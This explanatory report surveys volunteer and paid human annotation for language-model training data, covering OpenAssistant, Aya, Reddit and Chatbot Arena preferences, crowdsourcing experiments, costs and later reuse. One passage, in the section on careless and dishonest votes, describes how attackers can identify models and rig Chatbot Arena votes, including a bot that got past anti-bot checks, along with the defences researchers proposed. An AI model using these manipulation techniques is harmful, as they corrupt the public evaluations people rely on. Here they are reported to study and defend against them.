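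These results held when the researchers varied the assumed price of a human comparison from $1.00 to $1.60. They might not hold for larger models or a stronger generator, which could raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping.

Because a volunteer project pays no wages, the value of each comparison should matter more than the value per dollar. For helpfulness, 10,000 human comparisons from HelpSteer3 did better than any amount of synthetic data that the researchers tried with Llama and Qwen. But volunteers would have to supply thousands of comparisons of similar quality before this advantage appeared, and someone without volunteers could buy 10,000 synthetic comparisons for about $100 and get a decent model.

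### Preferences inferred from Reddit

Banerjee and colleagues also trained models on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), whose preference labels come from Reddit scores. When the later of two comments on the same post has the higher score, it is labeled as the preferred reply. The later comment has had less time to collect votes, so its higher score is unlikely to be due to timing alone.

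Models trained on SHP did worse than the untrained baseline in all three model families. The researchers suggest three reasons:

- Scores reward humour, visibility and fitting in with a community, as well as helpfulness.
- Reddit comments don't read like an assistant's replies, so SFT on them teaches the wrong style.
- The trained models' answers varied more in length than those of any other model in the study, which suggests that the examples were inconsistent.

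They had tried to clean the data by using only four question-and-answer forums, including ones for engineers and bakers, and taking at most one comparison per post. They also required the winning comment to have more than twice the other's score. The results were still poor, and they concluded that the preferences themselves were probably the problem. But this cleaning couldn't make the comments sound like an assistant's, so style remains a plausible explanation.

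An earlier experiment supports the explanation based on style. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 14 preference datasets. With a newer version of SHP, the model's average score went from 56.8 to 56.9, so the Reddit data made almost no difference overall. Tülu 2 had already been fine-tuned as an assistant, and the team didn't train it to imitate the comments first. Imitation may therefore have caused much of the damage in the 2026 study.

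A reward model trained on votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, averaged 57.8, almost the same as the 58.1 for one trained on Anthropic's paid comparisons. Stack Exchange users vote on whether an answer is useful, which is closer to what an assistant's developers want to know.

HelpSteer3's annotators were paid and Reddit's users were not, but the two groups were also doing different things. The 2026 study therefore does not isolate the effect of pay.

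| | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| People following instructions to judge replies | HelpSteer3 | OpenAssistant |
| Votes cast for some other purpose | Not tested | Reddit scores |

The study compares the top left of this table with the bottom right, so it can't isolate the effect of pay. Its evidence points more towards instructions and the type of reply, since none of the three suggested reasons for SHP's failure involves money. Reddit users would still upvote jokes if they were paid to vote. OpenAssistant's volunteers were unpaid, but their guidelines told them to put accuracy first and ignore length.

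Anthropic's paid crowdworkers mostly relied on their own judgement, and their data also did worse than HelpSteer3 in the study, even though the test prompts came from the same source. However, the study's appendix lists this dataset only as test data, so its training result deserves less weight than the other two.

### Votes by chatbot users

People also judge replies while using a chatbot. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two replies and asks which they prefer. Users get an answer to their own question, and on Chatbot Arena they can also try various models for free, so they may vote even if they don't care about open data or want to rank strangers' replies.

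These users can judge some answers better than annotators can. For example, someone who asks how to fix an error in their own program can run both suggestions, while an annotator would have to guess which one works. However, nobody trains the users or checks their votes. Each prompt may also be unique, so a site can't easily take a majority vote or plant questions with known answers.

Ivison and colleagues tested two sets of Chatbot Arena votes. In the table, higher scores are better.

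| Training data | Comparisons | Instruction following | Safety | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 2) | 0 | 44.2 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 50.8 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
| HelpSteer (paid) | 9,270 | 45.2 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF (paid) | 158,530 | 45.4 | 93.1 | 58.1 |

The votes improved instruction following by over six points, while the two paid datasets improved it by about one. But the votes also lowered safety by 24 to 34 points. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's voters generally prefer more toxic replies. Another possibility is that they dislike refusals. A person who asks for something risky and gets one refusal and one answer will probably vote for the answer, and a model trained on such votes learns to refuse less often.

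Training on the 2023 votes did less damage to safety with PPO than with DPO, giving a safety score of 79.4, so the training method matters as well as the data. OpenAssistant instructed its volunteers to mark down replies that lacked necessary warnings, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters follow their own preferences. A developer could still use Arena votes for harmless requests and get safety judgements from people who have been given instructions.

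### Finding careless and dishonest votes

Some users pick a reply at random just to get back to what they were doing. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to find them by showing replies from two models, one stronger than the other. Someone who reads the replies should prefer the stronger model's more often than someone who picks at random.

They give each user an attentiveness level η between 0 and 1. If attentive people prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a given user picks it with probability:

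½ + η(μ − ½)

In one pairing, the stronger model wins 74% of the time, so a fully attentive user (η = 1) would pick it at that rate. A user with η = 0.5 would pick it 62% of the time, and a random clicker 50%. Over 50 votes, the attentive user would pick the stronger model about 37 times and the random clicker about 25. That is usually enough to tell the two users apart, but ten votes would not be.

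The method works only if the developer knows roughly how much better the stronger model is. A user who picks it 60% of the time could be paying full attention to a small difference (μ = 0.6, η = 1) or little attention to a huge one (μ = 1, η = 0.2). Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen examples, which could make a large number of free votes more useful.

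They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each. Discarding the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point by one to six percentage points in all four of their main tests. As expected, filtering made no difference when both replies came from the same model.

In these simulations, a reward model supplied the attentive users' votes and the other votes were random. The tests therefore show that the method can find careless users if people behave this way, but real people may not. The filter would discard the votes of someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers, and it could keep the votes of someone who always picks the longer reply without reading it. Filtering might therefore remove votes that reflect unusual tastes along with random ones, which is a particular problem for a project meant to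 represent many kinds of people.

The method also isn't designed to handle dishonest votes. Companies want a high position on Chatbot Arena's public ranking, so some people have a reason to cheat. An attacker can work out which model wrote a reply and vote for that model regardless of the reply's quality. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes a program that sent 100 prompts to the live site and submitted votes, getting past two systems meant to block bots. Every vote was for a tie, to avoid distorting the real ranking. In the paper's simulations with 55,000 past votes, an attacker who cast 10% of the votes could change the ranking substantially.

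According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena limits votes from each internet address, tries to detect malicious users and removes duplicate prompts. But it also tells companies when testing of their models begins and what the models' aliases are, which could make cheating easier. Another group of researchers worked with the site on defences and, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), recommended verifying voters' identities and limiting how quickly they can vote.

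Dishonest votes would also lead a reward model to give high scores to the favoured company's style. OpenAssistant was less vulnerable because the other two rankers would usually outvote a lone cheat. Its volunteers also had less reason to cheat, since they mostly ranked one another's replies and no company stood to gain.

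## Experiments comparing paid and unpaid annotators

Researchers have occasionally given the same task to volunteers and paid workers. The volunteers were usually about as accurate, but they were harder to recruit, and in one study they were half as likely to finish. Most of these tasks had right answers, but in an experiment on writing, the volunteers' work was more original and less useful than the paid workers'. None of the researchers randomly assigned participants to be paid or unpaid.

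OpenAssistant and Aya can't show what difference pay makes, because they differed from paid projects in too many other ways. OpenAI screened and supported its contractors, while OpenAssistant accepted anyone and gave them a page of guidelines. They also had people rank different kinds of replies and collected different numbers of rankings. Aya covered many languages that paid projects did not. Any of these differences could make volunteer data better or worse. The gap between NVIDIA's two HelpSteer datasets, both built by paid annotators, shows that factors other than pay can have a large effect.

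Pay can affect data by changing who takes part and how they work. A retired chemist might join a volunteer project but never look for work on Mechanical Turk, while someone paid per item has a reason to hurry. When an experiment recruits paid and unpaid annotators separately, its results combine both effects.

### Finding planets

In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues made what they believed was the first experimental comparison of paid and unpaid annotators. They used a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search Kepler space telescope data for planets around other stars. Volunteers see a graph of a star's brightness over about 35 days and draw a box around any slight dip that looks like the effect of a planet passing in front of the star. The Planet Hunters team had added artificial dips to some graphs, so the researchers knew the right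 answers for those.

Mao and colleagues showed 1,000 graphs that volunteers had already marked to workers on Mechanical Turk. Of these graphs, 250 contained artificial dips. They randomly assigned each worker to one of three pay schemes. In a pilot, they set the rates so that someone working at the volunteers' pace would earn $4.80 an hour. The workers were much faster, and those paid per mark averaged about $11 an hour. The researchers then cut the rates per mark and per graph and ran the experiment again with 356 new workers.

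| Group | People | Precision | Recall | Seconds per graph | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | not given | 65.6% | 51.8% | 50 | none |
| 2.0 cents per mark | 118 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 28 | $4.80 |
| 3.3 cents per graph | 121 | 66.0% | 45.4% | 21 | $5.58 |
| 8 cents per minute | 117 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 35 | $4.80 |

Precision is the share of marks that were correct, and recall is the share of dips that people marked. For every 100 dips, the volunteers found about 52 and made 27 false marks, while the workers paid by the minute found about 50 and made 20.

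Results varied about as much between pay schemes as between volunteers and paid workers. Workers paid per mark drew 40% more marks per graph than those paid per minute, although both groups earned the same per hour. Per-minute pay cost about 4.6 cents a graph, 40% more than paying by the graph, and gave better precision and recall. The researchers assigned the schemes at random, so these differences are good evidence that how people are rewarded changes their work. OpenAssistant and Aya gave points for each contribution, which most resembles pay per graph, the scheme with the fastest work and the lowest recall.

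The comparison with volunteers is weaker because they had used a different website, with a different tutorial and extra questions, and included keen amateur astronomers. The extra questions may account for some of the 50 seconds they took. On the easiest graphs, volunteers had lower precision than workers paid per graph or per minute, but on the hardest they had higher precision than workers paid per graph or per mark.

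Paid workers could stop whenever they liked. The median session lasted 9 minutes for those paid per mark, 15 for those paid per graph and 18 for those paid per minute. A common reason for stopping was worry about doing the task badly, partly because a rejected job makes it harder to get work on Mechanical Turk later, a risk volunteers don't face. Mao and colleagues left out the volunteers' session figures because the two websites were too different for a fair comparison.

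### Rating photographs

Povoa's master's thesis, *Evaluating the impact of digital filters on the aesthetic appeal of photographs* (2014), has better figures on dropout. Povoa built a Facebook game in which people gave one to five stars to 90 photographs, each in its original form and with three Instagram filters. The volunteers were Povoa's contacts and people who came across the game. The paid participants came from Microworkers, a site for small online jobs, and earned 30 cents for every 20 images. Povoa and the thesis supervisor, J. A. Redi, also published a conference paper on paid and volunteer raters, *Crowdsourcing for rating image aesthetic appeal* (2014).

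| | Volunteers | Paid participants |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the game | 414 | 258 |
| Refused access to their Facebook profile | 121 | 36 |
| Did not finish the training | 142 | 46 |
| Finished the training but rated nothing | 18 | 4 |
| Finished at least one set of 20 images | 133 (32%) | 172 (67%) |
| Ratings given | 6,658 | 16,388 |
| Failed the reliability checks | 37 (28%) | 59 (34%) |

Some people left because of Facebook's permissions rather than the task. But even among those who granted access, only 45% of volunteers finished a set, compared with 77% of paid participants. The paid group supplied 71% of the ratings despite starting six days later.

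Povoa concluded that the volunteers who finished took the task more seriously than the paid participants did, but the evidence for this is weak. A difference between 28% and 34% could easily be chance in groups of this size. The paid participants also had roughly twice as many chances to fail one of the checks, which removed anyone who got more than one question about the photographs wrong. Each set of 20 images came with one question, and paid participants gave about 95 ratings each, while volunteers gave about 50. The other checks removed 20% of volunteers and 18% of paid participants.

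The experiment can't show which group was more accurate, because a photograph has no correct star rating. The checks could detect people who weren't looking at the photographs, but not people whose taste was unusual.

### Reading and labelling text

*An investigation of unpaid crowdsourcing* (Borromeo and Toyama, 2016) compared paid and unpaid workers on two text tasks. In one, they labeled each of 418 student comments about a mathematics professor as positive, negative or neutral. In the other, they copied details such as the title, authors and year of 70 research papers into a form. The paid workers came from CrowdFlower and earned 1 cent per comment or 2.5 cents per paper.

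| | Comments, paid | Comments, unpaid | Papers, paid | Papers, unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 46 | 43 | 21 invited |
| Total cost | $15.35 | none | $6.36 | none |
| Hours to finish | 2.9 | 44.8 | 2.3 | 228 |
| Accuracy | 76.1% | 76.3% | 27.1% | 89.6% |

The volunteers' and paid workers' accuracy on the comments differed by a single comment. The volunteers took 15 times as long, and some did far more than others. They averaged about 29 judgements each (standard deviation 61), while the paid workers averaged 15 (standard deviation 8).

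The unpaid group's better result for the papers mostly reflects who did the task. The unpaid group were members of the researchers' own laboratory, who could read Japanese and would benefit from the finished index. A third of the papers were in Japanese, so the researchers had expected the paid workers to reach 67% at most. About 20% of the paid responses were obvious spam. CrowdFlower offers quality checks, such as test questions with known answers, but the researchers didn't use them because the volunteers' website had no equivalent. The 228 hours were the laboratory members' deadline.

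Volunteers don't always match paid workers in accuracy. In an earlier experiment that Borromeo and Toyama cite, volunteers who counted malaria-infected blood cells on public screens took up tasks faster than paid workers on Mechanical Turk but were less accurate.

A larger comparison used Mark2Cure, a site where volunteers highlighted the names of diseases in summaries of medical papers. In *Citizen Science for Mining the Biomedical Literature*, Tsueng, Nanis and colleagues (2016) compared the volunteers with Mechanical Turk workers whom their group had paid to do the same task in an earlier study. At least 15 volunteers read each of 588 summaries, and the researchers kept the highlights that enough of them agreed on. They measured accuracy with the F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The volunteers' best F-score was 0.836, compared with 0.875 for the paid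 workers. The small gap may not be due to pay, since the two groups had different instructions and the researchers could block poor workers on Mechanical Turk but did not block any volunteers.

Mark2Cure lost many people during training. Of the 331 who finished the first tutorial, 234 finished the third and 212 labeled at least one summary. After five months of publicity, only about 40 people signed up in the first ten days, and numbers rose sharply only when a San Diego newspaper ran an article. Many of the readers who joined were retired, and older or retired people did at least 26% of the work.

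Tsueng and colleagues also tested how accuracy changed with the number of volunteers per summary. The largest improvement came from adding a third volunteer, which raised the F-score from 0.690 to 0.783. This somewhat supports OpenAssistant's choice of three reviews per message, at least for questions with fairly clear answers.

### Writing to order

Labels are easy to combine because several people can answer the same question and outvote a mistake. Voting can't turn three mediocre explanations of inflation into a good one, so the skill and effort of each writer matter more for written replies.

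In *Understanding the complementary nature of paid and volunteer crowds for content creation*, Flores-Saviaga, Granados and colleagues (2020) asked paid workers and volunteers to write keywords and slogans for non-profits that support women, and short Wikipedia biographies of notable women. The paid workers came from Mechanical Turk and earned 20 cents, plus bonuses, for a session of about 11 minutes. The volunteers were strangers on Twitter who had used hashtags such as #feminism and replied when the researchers messaged them. The study was small, with 20 slogans and 20 sets of keywords.

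| Measure | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Original keywords | 51% | 15% |
| Useful keywords | 46% | 100% |
| Gave exactly five keywords, as asked | 38% | 86% |
| Original slogans | 100% | 73% |
| Useful slogans | 44% | 89% |

The researchers used a generous definition of originality, counting any words that didn't appear on the non-profit's own website. One volunteer's slogan, which began "cyborgs with purple glasses" and called for more women engineers, was original but had little to do with the organisation's work on digital journalism. Usefulness is a more informative measure because members of the non-profits judged it, and the paid workers did about twice as well on it.

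The biographies produced a similar pattern. Volunteers were at least as good as paid workers at naming a woman who had no Wikipedia page. But of the volunteers who reached the second step, supplying facts about her, only 43% went on to organise the facts into an article, while all of the paid workers did. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers suggested names to paid workers who couldn't think of one.

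Flores-Saviaga and colleagues recommend using volunteers for ideas and paid workers to turn those ideas into finished text. An assistant project could apply this by having volunteers write prompts, where variety matters most, and paying people to write the replies. But the study probably underestimates volunteers like OpenAssistant's and Aya's, because its volunteers were answering an unexpected message from a stranger, while people who sign up for a project have already decided they want to do the work.

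### What is missing for language-model data

*Global MMLU* (2024), a translated version of a widely used multiple-choice test, used both paid and unpaid annotators. Paid professionals corrected machine translations into Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, while community volunteers corrected translations into a wider range of languages. The two groups edited different shares of the questions, but the researchers warn that this probably reflects how much time and money each group had, not how good the translations were. Comparing professionals in French with volunteers in another language would also mix up the effects of pay and language.

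Ranking replies is also difficult because it depends partly on taste. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI built a set of reward models from existing preference data, some of which its annotators checked by hand. Even trained annotators often couldn't tell which of two replies was better, and they discarded such pairs. When people relabelled checked pairs without help from language models, they matched the earlier labels 81% of the time on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Language models given similar human-labelled examples matched them 93% and 84% of the time. This comparison may favour the language models, because the earlier annotators had also used them. Still, good tools and examples may matter more for rankings than whether annotators are paid.

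The older results therefore probably apply best to OpenAssistant's checks for spam or the wrong language. They apply less well to rankings, where two groups can disagree without either being wrong, and even less well to long replies. They also predate chatbots, which let careless workers paste in fluent answers where in 2013 they could only guess.

A project could test the effect of pay directly by offering $15 an hour to a random half of 600 people who had signed up as volunteers. Everyone would get the same prompts, guidelines and reviews, and judges would grade the replies without knowing who was paid. If each paid person worked for five hours, the wages would come to $22,500. The researchers would need to count how many people in each group quit, and could train a model on each group's data. The experiment would show how pay changes the work of people who are already willing to volunteer.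 To learn whom pay attracts, the organisers could advertise in randomly chosen cities and mention money in only half of them.

Keeping paid and unpaid annotators apart would be difficult. In the pilot by Mao and colleagues, workers on different pay schemes found one another on internet forums and compared earnings. A volunteer who learned that someone else was getting $15 an hour for the same work might well leave.

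### What the volunteers' work would have cost

Each of Skywork's preference pairs took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes to annotate, and Liu and colleagues estimate that each cost between $0.10 and $0.70. The true cost was probably a little higher, because some of the researchers annotated pairs without extra pay. At the estimated prices, OpenAssistant's 625,000 tasks would have cost between $62,500 and $437,500.

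Skywork's annotators only judged existing replies, and writing one takes longer. OASST1 contains at least 61,000 assistant replies written by people. *Comparing Crowdsourcing and Friendsourcing*, a study of support for people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, gives one possible price. The researchers paid experienced Mechanical Turk workers $3 to write a reply to a carer's question. Another way to estimate the cost is to assume ten minutes per careful reply at $28 an hour, the lowest rate Meta paid for its Community Alignment dataset.

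| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Every task costs the same as a Skywork pair | $62,500 | $437,500 |
| Replies cost $3 each, other tasks the same as a Skywork pair | $239,000 | $578,000 |
| Replies take ten minutes at $28 an hour, other tasks cost the same as a Skywork pair | $341,000 | $679,000 |

These figures estimate what the same tasks would have cost, but a company could probably have bought equally good data for less. About three quarters of the tasks were checks, and a company that had screened its writers would have needed fewer checks. Many of the checks, such as marking a message as spam, also take less time than comparing two long replies. But Banerjee and colleagues assumed that a human comparison costs $1.30, which would bring the total to $812,500 before any extra for writing.

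At $3 each, the 138,844 pairs that Aya volunteers wrote from scratch would cost about $417,000. This estimate is rougher because the price comes from an American marketplace and the pairs are in 65 languages. Writers of some languages would accept less, while a company might need months to find anyone who writes in others.

Volunteer projects save this money, but someone still has to build the website, keep it running when thousands of people arrive at once, and store the data. Marketplaces such as CrowdFlower provide all of this for a fee, which made up less than $3 of the $15.35 that Borromeo and Toyama paid for their comments task. They estimated the cost of the unpaid version as zero, but that leaves out the server and the time they spent finding volunteers, which they found the hardest part.

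Moderation and support also take time. In 28 days, Tsueng and colleagues exchanged an estimated 466 emails with Mark2Cure's users, more than two for each person who contributed. They also published 204 tweets, nine blog posts and eight newsletters. Volunteers can do some of this work, as OpenAssistant's moderators and Aya's ambassadors did, but someone has to recruit and support those volunteers too.

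Hiring one engineer and one community manager for four months at $8,000 a month each would cost $64,000, slightly more than the lowest estimate for OpenAssistant's labour. By the highest estimate in the table, the volunteers saved more than ten times that amount. These costs don't fall much when a project is small, so paying for labels is usually cheaper for a project that needs only a few thousand.

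## What happened to the projects and their data after release

OpenAssistant closed in October 2023, nine months after it began collecting data. Aya continued, but as a series of models that relied more and more on synthetic data. Developers of open models were still training on both datasets in 2025 and 2026, though usually as a small part of the training mix. Some kept only the volunteers' prompts and had a language model write new replies.

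### How OpenAssistant ended

Yannic Kilcher, one of OpenAssistant's founders, announced the end of the project in a video on 24 October 2023. According to Willison's summary in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, Kilcher called the project a success because other teams had trained on its data, but admitted that the organisers could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and moderation teams.

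A team member gave a similar explanation on GitHub, which hosted the project's code. The founders all had jobs, companies or other projects, and too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over managing the servers and moderators, even though over 13,500 people had written and checked messages.

Contributions had also slowed long before the announcement. Volunteers added about 13,000 messages a week until the first release in April, then only about 1,600 a week until November. Meanwhile, the project was offering a free chat site, which cost money every time someone used it.

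Some followers were angrier about the team's silence than about the project's closure. In a GitHub complaint titled *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, JuliaBonita wrote that the team had promised a "revolution" and then stopped telling people what was going on. JuliaBonita also argued that people who felt let down would hesitate to volunteer for the next open project.

Another contributor, andrewm4894, agreed that communication had been poor but found the complaint too harsh, since the organisers were "all basically volunteers" too. andrewm4894 also pointed out that Kilcher had posted an update on Discord on 28 September. JuliaBonita replied that most people who cared about the project weren't on Discord. That is plausible, because the contributor survey announced on Discord had reached only about 2% of contributors. A single GitHub thread can't show how most volunteers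 felt, though the team member acknowledged that many people were unhappy about the ending.

### The final release, OASST2

OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* describes the last version of the data, which includes everything volunteers wrote up to 5 November 2023.

| | OASST1 | OASST2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 161,443 | 208,584 | +29% |
| All conversation trees | 66,497 | 70,642 | +6% |
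| Prompts waiting in the lottery | 52,159 | 44,550 | −15% |
| Trees in the main training file | 10,364 | 13,854 | +34% |
| Messages in the main training file | 88,838 | 135,174 | +52% |

The number of trees barely grew, but the main training file has about 50% more messages. Volunteers evidently spent the later months finishing conversations more than starting them, which was the purpose of the prompt lottery. The main file contains 4,376 deleted messages according to OpenAssistant's statistics, although OpenAssistant describes it as free of them, so developers should probably filter the file again before using it.

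The combined share of English and Spanish also fell, from about 72% of all messages to 64%, and Russian and Chinese each passed 10,000 messages. The smallest languages gained much less in the main training file than in the full release. Slovak went from 19 messages to 410 in the full release, but the main file includes none of them and only one of the 128 Bengali messages. The full release covers 41 languages and dialects, while the main file covers 28, only nine of which have more than 1,000 messages.

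### Which later models trained on the data

Few companies say what they train on, so evidence of how the datasets were later used comes from teams that publish their full training recipe. The most influential is Tülu 3, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024. Its instruction data included about 7,000 OpenAssistant conversations and 100,000 Aya pairs, and the institute generally kept replies that people had written.

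Later projects reused the recipe. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) describes a model trained on Tülu 3's 939,344 instruction examples, unchanged, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) presents the institute's own next assistant, which followed the same practices. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a fully open model, and took their OpenAssistant examples from OLMo 2's data (*Apertus*, 2025). *Olmo 3* (2025) and Xu, Turki and colleagues' *Apertus 1.5* (2026) give the same kind of breakdown for the successors to OLMo 2 and Apertus. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) breaks down the preference data for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long chain of reasoning.

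| Training data | Examples | From OpenAssistant | From Aya | Who wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, instructions | 939,344 | about 7,000 (0.8%) | 100,000 (10.6%) | Volunteers |
| Apertus, instructions | 4,184,087 | 7,047 (0.2%) | none listed | Probably volunteers |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, instructions | 2,268,468 | 6,800 (0.3%) | 98,597 (4.3%) | DeepSeek R1 |
| Olmo 3 Think, preferences | 200,000 | 1,762 (0.9%) | 4,078 (2.0%) | Two Qwen 3 models |
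| Olmo 3 Instruct, preferences | about 262,000 | 447 (0.2%) | 5,902 (2.2%) | Language models |
| Apertus 1.5, text instructions | 3,707,851 | 7,028 (0.2%) | 17,467 (0.5%), labelled synthetic | Probably volunteers for OpenAssistant |

The OpenAssistant counts for instruction data are all close to 7,000 because one group selected about that many conversations in 2024 and later teams mostly reused that selection, with slightly different filters. The models' use of the data is therefore not independent evidence of its quality. None of these recipes lists OASST2 separately, and they seem to make little use of the extra conversations from its last seven months.

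OpenAssistant's share of training data has shrunk because the rest of the data has grown. Apertus 1.5 used slightly fewer OpenAssistant examples than Apertus did, alongside 666,344 from a single set of maths problems. Text made up only 13.6% of the training sequences for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, and most of the rest were images. The OpenAssistant examples may matter a bit more than their share suggests, since Xu and colleagues say that the text data has only about 30,000 conversations of three or more turns, and many of OpenAssistant's are that long.

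Licensing helps explain why such old data is still used. The Apertus team excluded data with restrictive licences, which lowered a test model's average score on 13 benchmarks from 0.443 to 0.417. The preference prompts it dropped included those from No Robots, a dataset that Hugging Face had paid skilled annotators to write but had released for non-commercial use only. The team kept OpenAssistant's conversations but removed examples containing the name "Open Assistant", so that Apertus wouldn't name the wrong developer as its own.

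### When only the prompts survive

Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model, so its training required examples with long chains of thought, which the volunteers had not written. Its developers kept the OpenAssistant and Aya prompts but replaced the volunteers' answers with reasoning and answers generated by DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

The Olmo 3 team's method for building preference data also makes no use of the volunteers' rankings, which had taken much of OpenAssistant's effort. For each prompt, the team took one reply from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as the preferred one and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version as the rejected one, assuming that the larger model's reply would be better. This produces a clear difference in quality without anyone ranking the replies.

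The Olmo 3 developers also tested what each source contributed. They trained one model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then trained others on those examples plus up to 100,000 from one other source.

| Training data | Average of nine tests | AlpacaEval (open-ended answers) | HumanEval+ (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples only | 39.2 | 19.0 | 35.4 |
| With Aya | 41.9 | 30.2 | 30.5 |
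| With WildChat and OpenAssistant | 44.2 | 38.5 | 28.7 |
| With safety data | 40.9 | 33.0 | 31.7 |

Adding Aya's prompts made open-ended answers much better and programming somewhat worse. But adding safety data, which wasn't collected to improve general conversation, helped open-ended answers slightly more. Any ordinary requests would probably have helped a model trained mostly on maths, science and code. The nine tests are also in English, so they don't measure whether Aya improved the model in other languages, which was its purpose. OpenAssistant's contribution can't be isolated because the team tested it together with WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that supplied 12 times as many prompts to the final mix.

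For small languages, a few hundred human-written pairs can still be hard to replace. *BYOL* (2026) describes how researchers built models for Māori and for Chichewa, which is spoken in Malawi and neighbouring countries. They knew of no large instruction dataset made by people specifically for either language. They used Aya's 688 Chichewa pairs and also machine-translated Aya pairs from five widely spoken languages into both Chichewa and Māori. Their models therefore learned partly from the sort of translation that Aya's volunteers had tried to replace with native writing.

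Download counts are a poor measure of how much the data was used for training. Cohere Labs' *Aya Datasets* page on Hugging Face listed about 3,500 downloads for the volunteers' dataset and 11,700 for one version of the far larger Collection, which was built mostly automatically. One team can download a dataset many times without training on it, while Moxin's developers trained on Aya pairs without downloading Aya, because Tülu 3 included them. Citations are also a poor measure, since papers can use the data for other purposes. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) used Aya data to test a model in English and Hindi.

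### Aya's later models

Cohere For AI, now called Cohere Labs, released its next model, Aya 23, in May 2024, three months after Aya-101. Aya 23 covered 23 languages instead of 101 because its developers had concluded that spreading a model over so many languages hurt its performance in each.

Aya 23's 23 languages did not include Malagasy, which had the most pairs in the Aya Dataset, or Tamil, Telugu, Sinhala or Yoruba. This choice of languages excluded most of the volunteers' work, regardless of its quality. The model's training data included only about 55,000 of the 204,114 volunteer pairs, along with some 1.6 million synthetic examples generated by Cohere's Command R+ model.

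Aya Expanse, released in October 2024, kept the same 23 languages and relied more heavily on synthetic data. Cohere's researchers argued that no single model is a good teacher in every language, and that training on one teacher's output passes on its biases. They had several models answer each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best answer, a method they called data arbitrage. This addresses a weakness of synthetic data in smaller languages, but it depends on a reward model that can score Turkish or Hebrew answers accurately, which someone has to check against native speakers' judgement.

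Aya Vision, a model that also accepts images, continued in this direction. According to *Equally Fluent in Many Languages*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model's developers supplemented synthetic data with translations they refined in steps. Aya's volunteers had done this kind of refining by hand in 2023.

Cohere Labs then widened its language coverage again. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of 3.35-billion-parameter models small enough to run on a laptop or phone. According to Cohere Labs' *Unlocking AI's potential, one language at a time*, the models support more than 70 languages, and one version, Tiny Aya Earth, is strongest in African and West Asian languages. This coverage is closer to what Aya's volunteers were working towards than that of the two 23-language models.

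The coverage may be uneven. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared Tiny Aya with other models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that its performance was strongly skewed towards the languages with the most data and weak in languages with little or moderate data. Some of the other models were more than twice its size, which may explain part of the shortfall but not the skew.

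A reasoning version, described in Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker*, takes questions in 44 languages besides English but was trained on reasoning written in English. Long reasoning is especially hard to collect from volunteers because a single example can run to thousands of words. Developers are therefore likely to generate it with their best models, in the language those models handle best.

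Cohere Labs still collects some data from people. Its Aya red-teaming dataset contains about 7,400 harmful prompts in eight languages, with labels that separate harms recognised everywhere from those specific to a culture. Data like this would have been useful for Aya-101, which complied with almost every harmful request before safety training.

### What volunteers did next

Many people from Aya's community went on to build tests for language models. They helped make INCLUDE, published in 2024, which draws on about 197,000 questions from local exams, such as school-leaving papers and professional licensing tests, in 44 languages. A later project, Kaleidoscope, contains nearly 21,000 exam questions in 18 languages, and many of the questions require looking at an image.

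Collecting exam questions for a test such as INCLUDE suits volunteers better than writing demonstrations. Teachers and exam boards have already written the questions and checked the answers, so volunteers mainly need to find the papers, read the language and check that the questions were copied correctly. A test also stays useful as models improve, at least until they answer everything correctly, while a demonstration loses most of its value once a model can write a better one. The Apertus team used INCLUDE to measure whether filtering its training data had damaged the model's regional knowledge.

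Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open datasets, organised two projects that gave volunteers much smaller tasks than OpenAssistant had. In Data Is Better Together, which it ran with the annotation company Argilla in 2024, more than 300 people rated the quality of about 10,000 prompts from 1 to 5, without having to write replies. In FineWeb-C, which began at the end of that year, volunteers read extracts from web pages in their own language and rated how educational they were. Only some languages reached the target of 1,000 extracts.

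A thousand ratings is far fewer than the 14,597 Malagasy pairs in Aya, but developers can use them to train a classifier that sorts millions of web pages, so each rating influences far more text than a single demonstration could. Each rating also takes a volunteer only a minute or so. However, a misunderstanding can spread just as widely, and a classifier trained on two or three people's idea of "educational" applies that idea to a whole language.

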